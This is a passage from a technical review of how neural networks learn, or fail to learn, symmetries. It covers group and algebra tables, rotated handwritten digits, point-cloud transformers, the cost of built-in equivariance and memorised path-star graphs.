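Gu and colleagues prove the opposite for addition. They study the minimum-norm solutions, an idealised end point of training with weight decay. These solutions have the smallest sum of squared weights among all weight settings for which the right answer scores at least 1 higher than every other answer on every training cell.

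Several settings can share the smallest sum but give different predictions for held-out cells. A successful training run therefore shows only that one solution generalises. Gu and colleagues call a training set all-good if every minimum-norm solution reaches the target accuracy, no-good if none does, and mixed if only some do.

Their network adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the sum through one hidden layer. For this network, they prove that the table of any finite abelian group becomes all-good as its order grows, as long as the training set is a random sample of a fixed fraction of the cells. Even the worst minimum-norm solution then approaches perfect held-out accuracy.

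The proof first constructs a network with small weights that answers the whole table correctly, using a version of the Fourier solution with roughly log q frequencies. This network fits any training set drawn from the table, so a minimum-norm solution can't have larger weights. Networks with similarly small weights that are wrong on a substantial share of the table can produce only a limited number of error patterns. Each pattern covers so many cells that a large random training set is extremely unlikely to miss it, and a network that is wrong on a training cell has not fitted its data. As the table grows, the chance of missing a pattern shrinks faster than the number of patterns increases.

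Only the first half of the argument uses addition. The second half works for any table that a network can compute with small enough weights. Group structure helps in this proof because it makes such a network possible. Gu and colleagues have not extended the result to non-abelian groups, where the obvious construction needs d³ multiplications for a representation by d × d matrices.

The theorem describes a limit, so it guarantees nothing for a table of order 97. It also doesn't show that training reaches a minimum-norm solution, or how long that takes. In experiments with a network of the same type, the smallest share of the addition table at which all five runs reached perfect held-out accuracy fell from 33% at order 47 to 20% at order 211, in line with the theorem.

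It remains open whether a minimum-norm solution could complete a particular random square correctly by luck, which would make that training set mixed. The counting bound doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that nobody could reliably pick out the lucky solution without seeing the held-out answers.

### Addition with its symbols scrambled

If simplicity is what matters, we need a way to measure it, and an obvious candidate is the length of the formula. When q is prime, exactly one polynomial modulo q with neither variable's exponent above q − 1 describes each table. For addition, it is x + y, which has two terms.

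Gu and colleagues separately shuffled the rows, columns and output symbols of the addition table modulo 97, in ten different ways. The polynomials of the scrambled tables had a degree of 190 and between 9,108 and 9,134 nonzero terms out of a possible 9,409. Polynomials for eight random Latin squares had the same degree and between 9,107 and 9,127 terms, so these two measures did not distinguish the scrambled addition tables from random Latin squares.

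They then trained networks on 30% of each table, with three random starts per table.

| Table of order 97 | Runs that generalised | Median held-out accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled addition | 30 of 30 | 100.0% | 96.9% to 100% |
| Random Latin squares | 0 of 24 | 0.05% | 0% to 0.14% |

Both kinds of network fitted their training cells. The procedure that generated the random squares doesn't produce every Latin square with equal probability, so the counting bound does not strictly apply to them, but the networks did far worse than the bound requires.

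The networks did worse than guessing, which would get about 1% right. Gu and colleagues point out that a network can fall below chance by repeating symbols it has already seen in the same row or column, since these are always wrong. A learner that knew only the Latin property could rule out about half of the 97 symbols for a typical blank and get about 2% right. The networks had therefore not learned even this property, the only regularity in a random Latin square.

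Scrambling only renames the symbols, so each solution for the original table has a counterpart for the scrambled one, with weights of the same total size. The theorem for abelian groups therefore covers the scrambled tables too. The 30 runs took between 13,000 and 21,000 training steps to generalise, but about 93% of this variation came from the random starts rather than the scrambling.

The result also affects how researchers should look for symmetry. Shuffling the rows and columns separately breaks both associativity and the rule that f(a, b) equals f(b, a). A network that answered every cell correctly would therefore score badly on Hwang and Park's measure of symmetry violation, unless researchers first undid the shuffling. The quadrangle criterion still holds, because it only compares entries and doesn't depend on names. Gu and colleagues' network has separate embeddings for the first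 and second inputs. Shuffling rows and columns separately might make the task harder for a transformer that uses the same embedding for a symbol in both positions.

### Tables with a regular part and a random part

A table can also lie between these extremes. Gu and colleagues built tables of order 64 by giving each symbol two hidden parts, for example a bit and a number from 0 to 31. Combining two symbols then means adding their bits modulo 2 and looking up their numbers in a random Latin square of order 32. The network receives only 64 unrelated symbols, without their parts.

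These tables have a task symmetry, because flipping the bit of either input flips the bit of the answer and leaves the answer's number unchanged. In the example, each cell therefore belongs to an orbit of four, and any one of the four determines the other three. A larger regular part gives larger orbits. The last column of the table below gives the share of held-out answers that a learner could work out from the training cells if it knew this symmetry. The networks trained on about 30% of the cells, and the accuracies are medians over six runs.

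| How the parts of the symbols combine | One bit of the answer correct | Whole answer correct | Determined by symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 2 and modulo 32 | 99.8% | 90.9% | All |
| Addition modulo 2 and modulo 4, random square of order 8 | 99.2% | 59.4% | Nearly all |
| Addition modulo 2 twice, random square of order 16 | 98.2% | 1.7% | 99% |
| Addition modulo 2, random square of order 32 | 98.2% | 0.3% | 65% |
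| Random square of order 64 | – | 0.07% | None |

Guessing the whole answer would be right 1.6% of the time. With the random squares of order 16 and 32, the networks usually got one bit of the answer right over 98% of the time but got the whole answer right no more often than chance. They had learned a rule that carried over to unseen cells, but scoring only complete answers would have made it look as if they had learned nothing.

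A shortage of information cannot explain these failures. In the random square of order 16, each orbit contains 16 cells, and for more than 99% of held-out cells the training set includes at least one other cell from the same orbit. The symmetry and the training cells together determined almost the entire table, but the trained networks did not use the symmetry and got only 1.7% of the held-out cells right. A network therefore does not always generalise when symmetry supplies enough of the answers.

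More data helped with the finer parts of the answer. In another mixture, each symbol had three bits, which the network had to add modulo 2, and a part that followed a random square of order 8. With 20% of the table, the networks got one bit right in 94.8% of cases, all three bits in 39.8%, and the whole answer in 1.7%. With 30%, these figures rose to 99.9%, 99.8% and 88.2%, and with 40% the whole answer was right 98.5% of the time. To answer correctly, a network had to memorise the 64 arbitrary entries of the small random square, but it could then generalise to thousands of cells by combining those entries with the rule for the bits.

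Individual runs varied considerably around the median. With the random square of order 32, the share of correct bits ranged from 48% to 98%. A low figure can also come from testing for the wrong bit. When a table has two bits, their sum modulo 2 is an equally good third one. In one run, the bit that Gu and colleagues had chosen in advance was right only 46% of the time, while a different bit was right 99%.

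To check that the networks used these bits, they removed the part of the output weights associated with a learned bit. This changed the answers much more than removing random parts of the same size. Jeong and colleagues saw a similar partial rule on permutations, where networks learned whether a permutation was even or odd long before they could identify it. Similarly, the networks in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), which work on longer products, learn one irreducible representation after another, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group's elements. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, test separately for the identity element, commutativity and subgroups in networks trained on group operations. Such tests can detect knowledge that a single accuracy figure does not show.

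### Symmetry or low complexity?

A group table has more symmetry and a much shorter description than a random Latin square. Either difference could explain why networks learn the group table but not the random square.

Rank is a common measure of simplicity. A table of numbers has low rank if all its rows are mixtures of a few basic rows, so missing entries can be filled in. Huh (2026), in *Open Problem*, attributes the simplicity of group tables to associativity and points out that low rank cannot explain it. The rows of a Latin square are permutations of one another, and in the usual encoding, which marks the right answer with 1 and all others with 0, a group table has full rank. Huh also doubts that explanations based on small weights can account for learning such rules.

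Gu and colleagues proved that small weights are enough for abelian groups, at least in large tables. The two positions are compatible because a network only has to give the right answer the highest score, not reproduce the ones and zeros exactly. The transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues did this for 113 numbers using five frequencies, so its scores came from a much simpler table than the exact encoding.

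The theorem of Gu and colleagues assumes training data that covers a fixed share of the table, whereas Huh asks whether a special training method could recover a group table of order n from roughly n log n cells. For a table of order 97, that is about 440 cells, or 5% of the table. Nobody has proved that this many cells is enough.

*Functional Compression as Occam's Razor* (Huh, Horesh and Jeong, 2025) analyses the method's own measure of complexity. Each symbol has three n by n matrices, one for its role as first input, one for its role as second input and one for its role as answer. The score of an answer is the trace of the product of the matrices for the two inputs and the answer, divided by n. The matrices must reproduce the table exactly, giving the right answer a score of 1 and the others a score of 0. The complexity of a table is the lowest sensitivity that such matrices can have,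 where sensitivity measures how strongly the scores of the right answers change when the matrices change slightly.

Huh and colleagues prove that this value is never below 3n², or 75 for a table of order 5. The only Latin squares that reach this minimum are group tables and their renamed versions. Addition modulo 5 therefore has a complexity of exactly 75, while the square at the start of this section has a higher one. Since the simplest Latin squares by this measure are exactly the group tables, up to renaming, comparing groups with random squares cannot show whether group structure or simplicity helps a network.

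Within a single family of groups, weight decay, which favours small weights, seems to matter more than the size of the group. In *Symmetry without a manifold*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) trained networks of different widths on half of the modular addition table. Held-out loss fell exponentially as the networks got wider. Changing the weight decay altered the rate by a factor of 47, while changing the modulus altered it by a factor of only 1.1, provided the modulus was at least 47. The two effects were less clearly separated in networks with a more common type of neuron, unless they had more training data. All these tasks were addition, so the experiment gives little evidence about why addition is learnable.

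### Small algebras with and without extra laws

Separating symmetry from simplicity requires tables that are simple but break the group laws. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2026), in *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*, trained networks on many such tables. A finite-dimensional algebra consists of lists of numbers that one can add and multiply, where multiplication distributes over addition, so u(v + w) = uv + uw and (u + v)w = uw + vw. The complex numbers are an example, with each pair (a, b) standing for a + bi.

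In most of the experiments, the elements were pairs of numbers modulo 7. There are 49 such pairs, so the multiplication table has 2,401 cells. Because multiplication distributes over addition, the whole table follows from the four products of the basic elements (1, 0) and (0, 1) with themselves and each other. Each product has two coordinates, so eight numbers determine the table. Even an algebra that is neither associative nor commutative is therefore far simpler than a random table.

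There are 7⁸, or 5,764,801, ways to choose the eight numbers, and about 98% of them give an algebra whose multiplication is neither associative nor commutative and has no identity element. Notsawo and colleagues sorted the algebras by these three properties and sampled ten from each category that occurred. As with group tables, networks generalised sooner when they had more training data.

Networks learned fastest on algebras classified as associative and commutative but without an identity element. Algebras classified as associative only came second. Networks learned the other categories at almost the same speed, even though one had all three properties and another had none. Notsawo and colleagues conclude that associativity helps mainly when there is no identity element. Their explanation is that an identity restricts which matrices can represent the algebra, so the network has fewer solutions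 to find.

Notsawo and colleagues' counts cast doubt on the finding that an identity element slows learning. Two choices determine an algebra of this size with an identity. Any of the 48 nonzero elements can be the identity, and any of the 49 elements can be the square of one further element. There are therefore 48 × 49 = 2,352 such algebras, all associative and commutative, but Notsawo and colleagues counted only 996. The other 1,356 must be among the 1,741 that they classified as associative and commutative without an identity. If they drew their samples from these lists, most of the algebras in their fastest category probably had an identity, so the experiment cannot show that having one slows learning.

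Networks took longer to generalise when the products had higher rank, meaning that they spanned more independent directions, and when more of the eight numbers were nonzero. Both findings favour simplicity as an explanation, but low rank also makes the task easier by reducing the number of possible answers. If the rank is 1, every product lies on a single line, so only seven of the 49 elements can be answers.

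Networks probably learn algebras with many zeros faster because these algebras tend to be simpler in other ways, such as having low rank. Notsawo and colleagues suggest instead that the network is sensitive to the coordinates in which the algebra is written. However, their networks received each element as a separate symbol with its own random embedding, without its coordinates. Changing the coordinates therefore only renames the symbols, which should make no difference, as in the experiment with scrambled addition.

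### One multiplication in different codes

A network that can learn any renamed version of a table may not recognise that two versions are the same operation. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *From Symmetry to Invariance*, tested this with the finite field of eight elements, a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each element can be written as three bits, whose meaning depends on the choice of three elements called a basis.

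The 168 ordered bases give only 56 different multiplication tables. Squaring every element of a basis gives another basis with the same table, because squaring preserves both addition and multiplication in this field. Squaring three times returns the original basis, so the bases fall into 56 Galois orbits of three bases each. Zhang and Zhang used two bases from each orbit for training and kept the third for testing. Every table in the test had therefore already appeared in training, so the network only had to recognise which one it was.

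| What the network received | What it had to give | Held-out accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two elements and the number of the orbit | Their product | 100% | 34.4% |
| Two elements and a description of the basis | Their product | 34.2% | 34.4% |
| Description of one basis | The number of its orbit | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Descriptions of two bases | Whether they share an orbit | 86.9% | 50% |
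| Description of one basis | The basis after squaring | 99.6% | – |

For products, the baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer for the two elements. For the orbit tasks, it is random guessing. The description of the basis contains enough information to find the right table, but the networks did not use it. Networks trained to name the orbit memorised all 112 training bases and failed on the others. Similar networks trained to compare two bases recognised most of the pairs from the same orbit, so whether a network appeared to have learned the symmetry depended on its training task.

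The result for squaring is near-perfect because one short rule works for every basis. Each element of a basis is written as three bits. In the version of the field that Zhang and Zhang used, squaring keeps the first bit, replaces the second with the third, and replaces the third with the sum of the original second and third bits modulo 2. The numbers assigned to the 56 orbits are arbitrary, so a network can learn them for the training bases without learning how bases in the same orbit are related.

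Zhang and Zhang then used the learned squaring rule to solve the original problem. They applied it twice to each basis to obtain the whole orbit, and a fixed program outside the network picked the member that came first in a set order. All three bases usually led to the same choice, which served as a label for the orbit. Given this label, a network multiplied correctly 99.7% of the time on the held-out bases. The network had learned to move between equivalent bases, but the researchers supplied the procedure for choosing a common label. In a field of 16 elements, networks still compared bases well but predicted the squared basis less reliably, which made multiplication less accurate.

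## Rotated digits and 3D shapes: symmetries seen only in part

Zhang and Zhang's networks had seen two of the three bases in every orbit and still could not identify the orbit of the third. The same problem arises with pictures. A picture of a chair still shows a chair when rotated, so all the rotated versions of a picture form an orbit with a single correct label. A network that sees some objects at every angle and others at only a few could in principle learn from the complete orbits that rotation doesn't change the label, and then recognise the other objects at new angles.

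### Digits with one missing pose

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made eight versions of every image, rotated in steps of 45°. They chose one digit, such as 5, and set aside all its upright images as a separate test. They split the remaining images at random, with 90% for training and 10% for an ordinary test, so the training set contained 5s at seven angles and the other nine digits at all eight. They repeated the experiment for all ten digits, each time setting aside the upright images of a different one.

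They trained three common kinds of network: a fully connected network, a convolutional network (which applies the same small feature detectors all over the image), and a vision transformer (which cuts the image into patches and compares them). All three were about as accurate on the ordinary test images as on their training images, but considerably less accurate on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data instead of the usual 20 did not help, so there was no sign of grokking.

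Passing the ordinary test is weak evidence that a network has learned how rotation works, because for each test image the training set contains many examples of the same digit at the same angle. A network could pass by learning separately what each digit looks like at each angle. Only the missing pose requires it to use what it learned from other digits.

Some of the errors on the missing pose may have other causes. An upright 6 looks like an upside-down 9, and *LieAugmenter* (2025), which presents a method for discovering symmetries in data, points out that a model may confuse the two more often if it has learned rotation better. This could lower the scores for 6 and 9, but it hardly explains failures on the other digits. The training set can also mislead the model. If it contains no upright 5s, for example, being upright counts as evidence against 5, even when 5 is the right answer.

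All three networks became more accurate on the missing pose when Perin and Deny used more angles, and with enough angles the networks succeeded. Perin and Deny's theory supports the explanation that the networks never learned the rotation rule, and that the nearest training images had become similar enough to the missing ones. The other possible explanation is that the networks needed more evidence before they could learn the rule.

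### What a fixed measure of similarity can infer

The theory treats a very wide network as a kernel machine. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The machine predicts the label of a new image from a weighted sum of the image's similarities to the training images, with the weights chosen to reproduce all the training labels. The Recursive Feature Machines that Tomàs and colleagues studied also work this way, but they adjust the kernel as they learn. In an infinitely wide network with the usual scaling of weights, the architecture determines the kernel and training does not change it. This is the extreme case of the lazy training described by Kumar and colleagues.

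A small example shows what such a machine can infer. It uses four images, a 4 and a 6 each shown upright and upside down. The 4s are labelled +1 and the 6s −1. The machine has to predict the label of the upright 4 from the other three images. Suppose each image has a similarity of 1 to itself, a to the other image of the same digit, and b to each image of the other digit.

Now arrange the images in a ring so that the digits alternate: upright 4, upright 6, upside-down 4, upside-down 6. Starting from any image and going round the ring, the similarities are 1, b, a and b. Because this list is the same for every starting point, a Fourier transform splits the complete table of similarities into separate waves, each with its own strength, or power:

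- frequency 0 has power 1 + a + 2b
- frequency 1 has power 1 − a and occurs twice
- frequency 2 has power 1 + a − 2b

The labels around the ring are +1, −1, +1 and −1, which is a pure wave of the highest frequency. Perin and Deny prove that the error on one missing image is

error = (1/power at the highest frequency) ÷ (average of 1/power over all frequencies).

The prediction is the correct label times (1 − error), so the machine classifies the digit correctly as long as the error is below 1. The formula holds for any number of rotations if the similarity between two images depends only on the number of steps between them on the ring. The table shows the results for two choices of a and b.

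| | Turned copies more alike (a = 0.5, b = 0.2) | Different digits more alike (a = 0.2, b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | 1.9, 0.5, 0.5, 1.1 | 2.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 |
| 1/power at the highest frequency | 0.91 | 5.00 |
| Average of 1/power | 1.36 | 1.99 |
| Error | 0.67 | 2.51 |
| Prediction for the missing 4 | +0.33 (right) | −1.51 (wrong) |

Both cases have the same symmetry, and in each the machine is trained on the 6 in both positions. They differ only in the similarities, which determine whether the answer is right. Only the upside-down 6 could have shown how turning affects another digit. Leaving it out changes the predictions to +0.38 and −0.60, so including the complete orbit of the 6 made both predictions worse. The machine uses the extra image only as one more example with the label −1.

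The two parts of the formula have a geometric meaning. The power at the highest frequency, 1 + a − 2b, is the squared distance between the average 4 and the average 6, in the kernel's distance. Perin and Deny call this class separation, and a larger separation reduces the error. The average of 1/power reflects how densely the images fill their orbits. If turned copies of a digit are very similar, 1 − a is close to zero, its inverse is large, and the error is small. Adding more angles has the same effect, because neighbouring images on each orbit become more alike.

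### Testing the theory on real digits

Real digits do not form such a regular ring. A rotated 4 may be closer to one 6 than to another, and the images of one digit may lie closer together than those of another digit. Perin and Deny therefore averaged the similarities to make them regular. They say this step has no justification in advance, and they checked it by comparing the formula with the kernel machine's exact predictions on many pairs of images, each with eight rotations.

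The formula closely tracked the exact errors for fully connected networks with one or five hidden layers, and for a convolutional network with an ordinary final layer. It also qualitatively matched the errors of trained networks of normal width. In the fully connected case, the two parts of the formula, class separation and density, corresponded roughly to distances between images in pixel space. Class separation grew with the distance between the average images of the two digits, and density was higher when the rotated images lay closer to their own average.

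For a more realistic test, they used all ten digits with 13 handwritten examples of each. They applied the formula to pairs of images and combined the results into a predicted accuracy. As the number of angles increased, the predicted accuracy and a trained network's accuracy rose gradually and in a similar way. The network's accuracy never jumped ahead of the prediction, which was based only on similarity, as it should have if the network had learned the rotation rule.

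This is good evidence that these networks succeed by relying on nearby examples, although the formula matches the results only approximately. With 13 examples per digit, it predicted which pairs of digits would be harder but not how large the errors would be. Perin and Deny also cannot rule out that networks with different starting weights, deeper architectures or other data would learn the symmetry.

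Perin and Deny argue that their result is compatible with the idea that networks prefer simple solutions, because studies of this preference usually define simplicity as smoothness, meaning that similar inputs get similar outputs. The rotation rule is short to state, but an upside-down 4 can share more pixels with a 6 than with an upright 4. A preference for smooth functions can therefore make a network less likely to learn the rule. Perin and Deny also derive a version of the formula for any finite group, in which irreducible representations replace the frequencies.

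### Transformers and three-dimensional shapes

*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. The researchers trained a small transformer, with about 51,000 weights, to name objects from point clouds, which are sets of coordinates of points on an object's surface. They used data augmentation, adding transformed copies of the training examples with the same labels, and varied both the kind of transformation and the number of copies per object.

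One of their datasets, ModelNet10, contains ten categories of everyday objects. Another has five artificial shapes: a sphere, a ring, a ring with two holes, two separate spheres and two linked rings. The researchers measured invariance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions for an object and for its transformed copies. Hwang and Park's symmetry violation is based on the same divergence, but Santos-Escriche and colleagues used it only for measurement, not in the training loss.

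The transformer learned some symmetries from far fewer copies than others. On ModelNet10, shifts and changes of size were easiest, followed by rotations and reflections, then combinations such as a rotation with a shift. Transformations that change angles, such as stretching and shearing, needed many more copies and still gave worse results. Stretching a ring does not remove its hole, so the labels of the artificial shapes cannot explain this difference.

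The difficulty with combinations is surprising at first, because a network that is exactly invariant to rotations and to shifts is also invariant to both together. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, a rotation with a shift has six degrees of freedom instead of three, so the same number of copies covers the possible transformations more thinly. Second, the same parts of the network must meet several conditions at once. Third, small errors in meeting each condition may add up. They have not shown which of these explanations hold, but giving the transformer more attention heads, which work in parallel, made little difference.

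They then tested whether invariance extends beyond the transformations used in training.

| Transformation | Range in training | Range in the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with or without reflection | 0° to 90° | 90° to 180° |
| Shift | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Enlargement | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |

The transformer stayed approximately invariant in the harder test, though shifts were the most difficult. PointNet, a network with special modules for aligning point clouds, had the best overall accuracy, with the transformer close behind. On the larger shifts, the transformer was slightly more accurate than PointNet, while DeepSets, which processes each point separately before adding up the results, did little better than random guessing. In another experiment, transformers trained to predict properties of molecules also performed well on larger rotations and changes of size,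 but less well on larger shifts.

### How the transformer can become invariant

Santos-Escriche and colleagues looked inside the trained transformers for an explanation. To decide how much one point should influence another, attention computes a score from their coordinates, which has the form

score = xᵢᵀ B xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ represent the two points and B is a learned matrix. If B only multiplies every coordinate by the same number, the score is proportional to the inner product of the points. This depends on their distances from the centre and the angle between them, neither of which changes under rotation. For example, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) have an inner product of 1. After a quarter turn they are at (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and their inner product is still 1.

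The learned matrix does not need to have exactly this form, because attention depends only on the differences between the scores for a given point. In a transformer trained with 16 rotated copies per object, the attention patterns barely changed when the researchers rotated objects that were not in its training data.

For shifts, attention concentrated on a single landmark point. The attention layer's output pointed roughly opposite to its input, as expected if the network subtracts the landmark's position from the others. Positions relative to a landmark stay the same when the whole object moves. The subtraction requires a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. A reduced model with residual connections learned to classify the artificial shapes and ignore shifts, but the same model without them could not do both.

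Layer normalisation affects how the model handles changes of size, because it rescales the numbers that represent each point to a standard size. The residual connection still carries information about the original size, but the attention output was much larger and masked most of that information.

The reduced models show that these mechanisms can produce invariance, and the patterns in the full transformers are consistent with the same mechanisms. But Santos-Escriche and colleagues did not alter the mechanisms in a trained transformer to see whether it lost its invariance. So the evidence is weaker than for modular addition, where Nanda and colleagues deleted the key frequencies and the network's answers got worse.

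These results do not contradict Perin and Deny's, because the two studies tested different kinds of generalisation. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained the transformer on every category at many angles, then tested it on larger rotations of the same categories. The digit networks had to transfer what they had learned from rotations of nine digits to a tenth. Rotating nine of the ten object categories during training and keeping the last in one position would link the two studies directly.

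The inputs also differ. A network that receives coordinates can directly compute inner products, which do not change under rotation. A pixel image has no such simple quantity. Attention alone does not explain the better result, since the vision transformer in Perin and Deny's experiment also used attention.

### Building the symmetry in

If researchers know the symmetry in advance, they can choose an architecture that guarantees it. A convolutional network becomes invariant to shifts if its final stage averages each feature detector's response over the whole image, because moving the digit only changes where the detector responds. In the small example above, this corresponds to a kernel with a = 1, which does not distinguish two images in the same orbit. The power 1 − a is then zero, its inverse is infinite, and the error is zero.

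Perin and Deny confirmed this on digits that they shifted sideways, so that pixels leaving one edge re-entered at the other. The network with averaging made no errors on the missing position, while one with an ordinary final layer did not generalise well. Errors on rotated digits were also very low, although averaging does not guarantee invariance to rotation. They suspect this is because small fragments of a digit look alike at different angles. When the feature detectors did not overlap, the network got some pairs of digits wrong.

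The same effect appears in very small networks trained to copy numbers. In 1998, the psychologist Gary Marcus tested whether networks trained to copy only even binary numbers, which always end in 0, could also copy odd ones. People usually can. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) trained two single-layer networks, one ordinary and one convolutional, on the 16 even numbers with five binary digits. On the 16 odd numbers, the ordinary network was right 12% of the time and the convolutional network 100%.

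In the ordinary network, the weights attached to the last input digit never changed, because that digit was always 0 in training. The convolutional network used the same weights at every position, so it could apply what it had learned from the other four digits to the last one. A rule that always writes 0 in the last place fits the even numbers equally well, so the assumption that every digit follows the same rule came from Mitchell and Bowers's choice of architecture.

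Building in a symmetry has a drawback when the data follow it only approximately. *The Symmetry Budget* (Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this drawback for a simple task, learning a linear map between signals made of d numbers arranged in a circle. An unconstrained model has d² adjustable numbers, while a fully equivariant one, which treats every position alike, has only d. Models that are equivariant to only some of the shifts around the circle fall in between, with d²/k adjustable numbers, where k divides d.

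Suppose that the true map is equivariant except for a deviation of size ε with no particular structure. If there are n training examples with noise of size σ, the expected error is approximately

ε² × d/(d − 1) × (1 − 1/k) + σ²d²/(kn).

The first term is the cost of assuming too much symmetry, and the second is the cost of estimating many numbers from noisy data. Both change in a straight line with 1/k, so their sum is always lowest at one end. The best choice is full symmetry when there are fewer than

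n* = σ²d(d − 1)/ε²

examples, and no built-in symmetry when there are more. For d = 12, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3,300 examples, and Mohammad and colleagues measured a crossover at 3,357. With ε = 0.4, it gives 206, and they measured 224.

Building in part of a symmetry helps if the deviation from the full symmetry has a symmetry of its own. In one experiment with signals of 12 numbers, the true map was nearly equivariant to shifts by three places. The fully equivariant model was best up to about 50 examples, the model with the smaller symmetry from about 80 to 2,500, and the unconstrained one from about 5,000. A small non-linear network showed a similar crossover between full symmetry and none: at ε = 0.4, the equivariant version was better with up to 800 examples and worse with 3,200. These experiments are too simple for a designer to estimate from them how much data a large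 network needs, but they show why the best choice can change as datasets grow.

Augmentation is the more flexible alternative. Santos-Escriche and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Its second version had equivariance built into the architecture, while the third relies on augmentation. But training on augmented data does not automatically make an ordinary network equivariant. A network that already has a symmetry keeps it when trained on fully symmetric data, but a randomly initialised network almost never has it.

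In *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026) asked whether symmetric data at least restrict training by keeping some additional combination of the weights constant. They proved that this does not happen for almost every random start when the symmetry group is finite and the loss belongs to a class that includes the logistic loss. With squared error, it can happen in some architectures, including linear ones.

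### Why algebra tables can give the opposite result

Networks trained on part of an addition table can fill in the rest, but networks trained on part of a digit's orbit did not generalise to the missing pose. One difference is that associativity ties nearly every missing sum to several known ones, while seeing a 3 at every angle does not by itself determine how to classify an upright 5. That inference requires assuming that all digits behave alike when rotated, and the corresponding assumption fails for some letters, since an upside-down M looks like a W.

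This difference follows from logic, but no experiment has shown that it explains the networks' behaviour. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Gu and colleagues found networks that failed on tables where the symmetry and the training cells together determined 99% of the held-out answers.

Nearby examples are also much more useful for digits. The symbols in an addition table start with random embeddings, so similarity between them is initially unrelated to the answers. A digit network can do well on its training images and the ordinary test by comparing images, so training does little to favour the rotation rule. On the efficiency account of Varma and colleagues, the rule may also not reduce the weights needed, because small weights could already be enough to recognise a digit at seven or eight separate angles. They tested this account on modular addition, not on images. Perin and Deny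 also list no weight decay in their training settings, whereas Nanda and colleagues needed it for their transformer to generalise. Repeating the digit experiment with weight decay would be a simple way to check whether this matters.

Perin and Deny's explanation is that the kernel cannot adapt to the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues' experiments with lazy training support the idea that it matters whether features change during training. So do the results of Tomàs and colleagues, whose kernel machines adjust their features and answered all the held-out sums correctly after training on a random half of the addition table modulo 61. For rotated digits, a fixed kernel and trained networks agree, which fits this explanation, but Perin and Deny did not test whether networks with stronger feature learning do better.

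The choice of held-out examples matters too, even for a learner that can adjust its features. In most algebra experiments, the missing cells are scattered at random, whereas Perin and Deny removed every example of one digit in one position. Tomàs and colleagues' kernel machines failed on a similarly systematic gap, the doubles in the addition table. They also failed on multiplication modulo 61 when the team removed the cells that a particular reflection leaves in place. Moving another 20 randomly chosen cells from the training set to the test set raised accuracy to 98% for one type of kernel.

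The comparison with digits is imperfect, because the cells removed from these tables were the ones that the reflection could not link to any training cell. But rotation links an upright 5 to the 5s at the other seven angles, so the digit networks had related examples in their training data and failed to use the connection.

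## Memorised graphs: geometry without a general rule

A transformer that memorises a large graph from separate edges can learn to find routes through it, making the kind of connection that the digit networks missed. Its embeddings also become orderly, although no rule could predict the edges. Memorised graphs are therefore a good test of the claim that geometry inside a network comes from a rule it has learned.

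### Why the path is hard to find in a prompt

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that looks easy but that language models fail. In a path-star graph, several separate paths of equal length, called arms, lead outwards from a root. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the root and the last node of one arm, called a leaf. The model has to write out the path from the root to that leaf. Only one edge leads from each node back towards the root, so the model could solve the task by tracing the path back from the leaf and reversing it.

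During training, a language model predicts each symbol from the correct symbols before it. Suppose the path is root, A, B, C. To predict C, the model only needs to find the edge in the prompt that leads outwards from B, because B is already in its input. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut works for every node except the first after the root, because the root has an edge to every arm.

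Once the model uses the shortcut, predicting the later nodes does not train it to trace the path back from the leaf. It has to learn the several-step calculation for the first node separately, without feedback on any single step. After training, both a transformer and Mamba, a type of network that does not use attention, instead picked an arm at random and followed it to the end.

Training a model to predict the whole path without seeing the earlier nodes solved the task in some settings, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that it did not work consistently. Models of this type can represent a solution, but according to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), it is still an open question whether ordinary next-symbol training can lead them to it.

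### Storing the graph in the weights

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that had to store the graph in their weights instead of reading it from the prompt. Each network trained on one fixed graph, with two kinds of example: a node followed by one of its neighbours, and a leaf followed by the whole path from the root to that leaf. In the test, the network received only a leaf and had to produce its path.

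| Where the graph is | Number of arms | Nodes per path, with the root | Accuracy on unseen paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 2, 10 or 20 | 5 | No better than picking an arm at random |
| In the weights | 5,000 | 5 | Perfect or far above chance |
| In the weights | 10,000 | 6 or 10 | Perfect or far above chance |

Accuracy reached 100% on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, compared with 0.01% for picking one of 10,000 arms at random. Mamba also succeeded.

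Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the network on every edge of the graph in both directions, and on the path examples for 75% of the leaves. They held out only the path examples for the other 25%. The network had therefore memorised each edge on a held-out path, but no training example had linked the leaf to any node beyond its immediate neighbour, so it inferred its answers about held-out leaves from the edges. Hwang and Park, by contrast, held out distances between pairs of nodes in their graph tasks.

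The graph does have a task symmetry, because exchanging two whole arms, node for node, leaves it unchanged and turns the question about one leaf into the question about another. A network could use this symmetry to apply what it learned from the 75% to the rest, much as the digit networks could have applied what they learned about rotation from other digits. To do so, it needs information about which nodes belong to the same arm, and only the memorised edges contain that.

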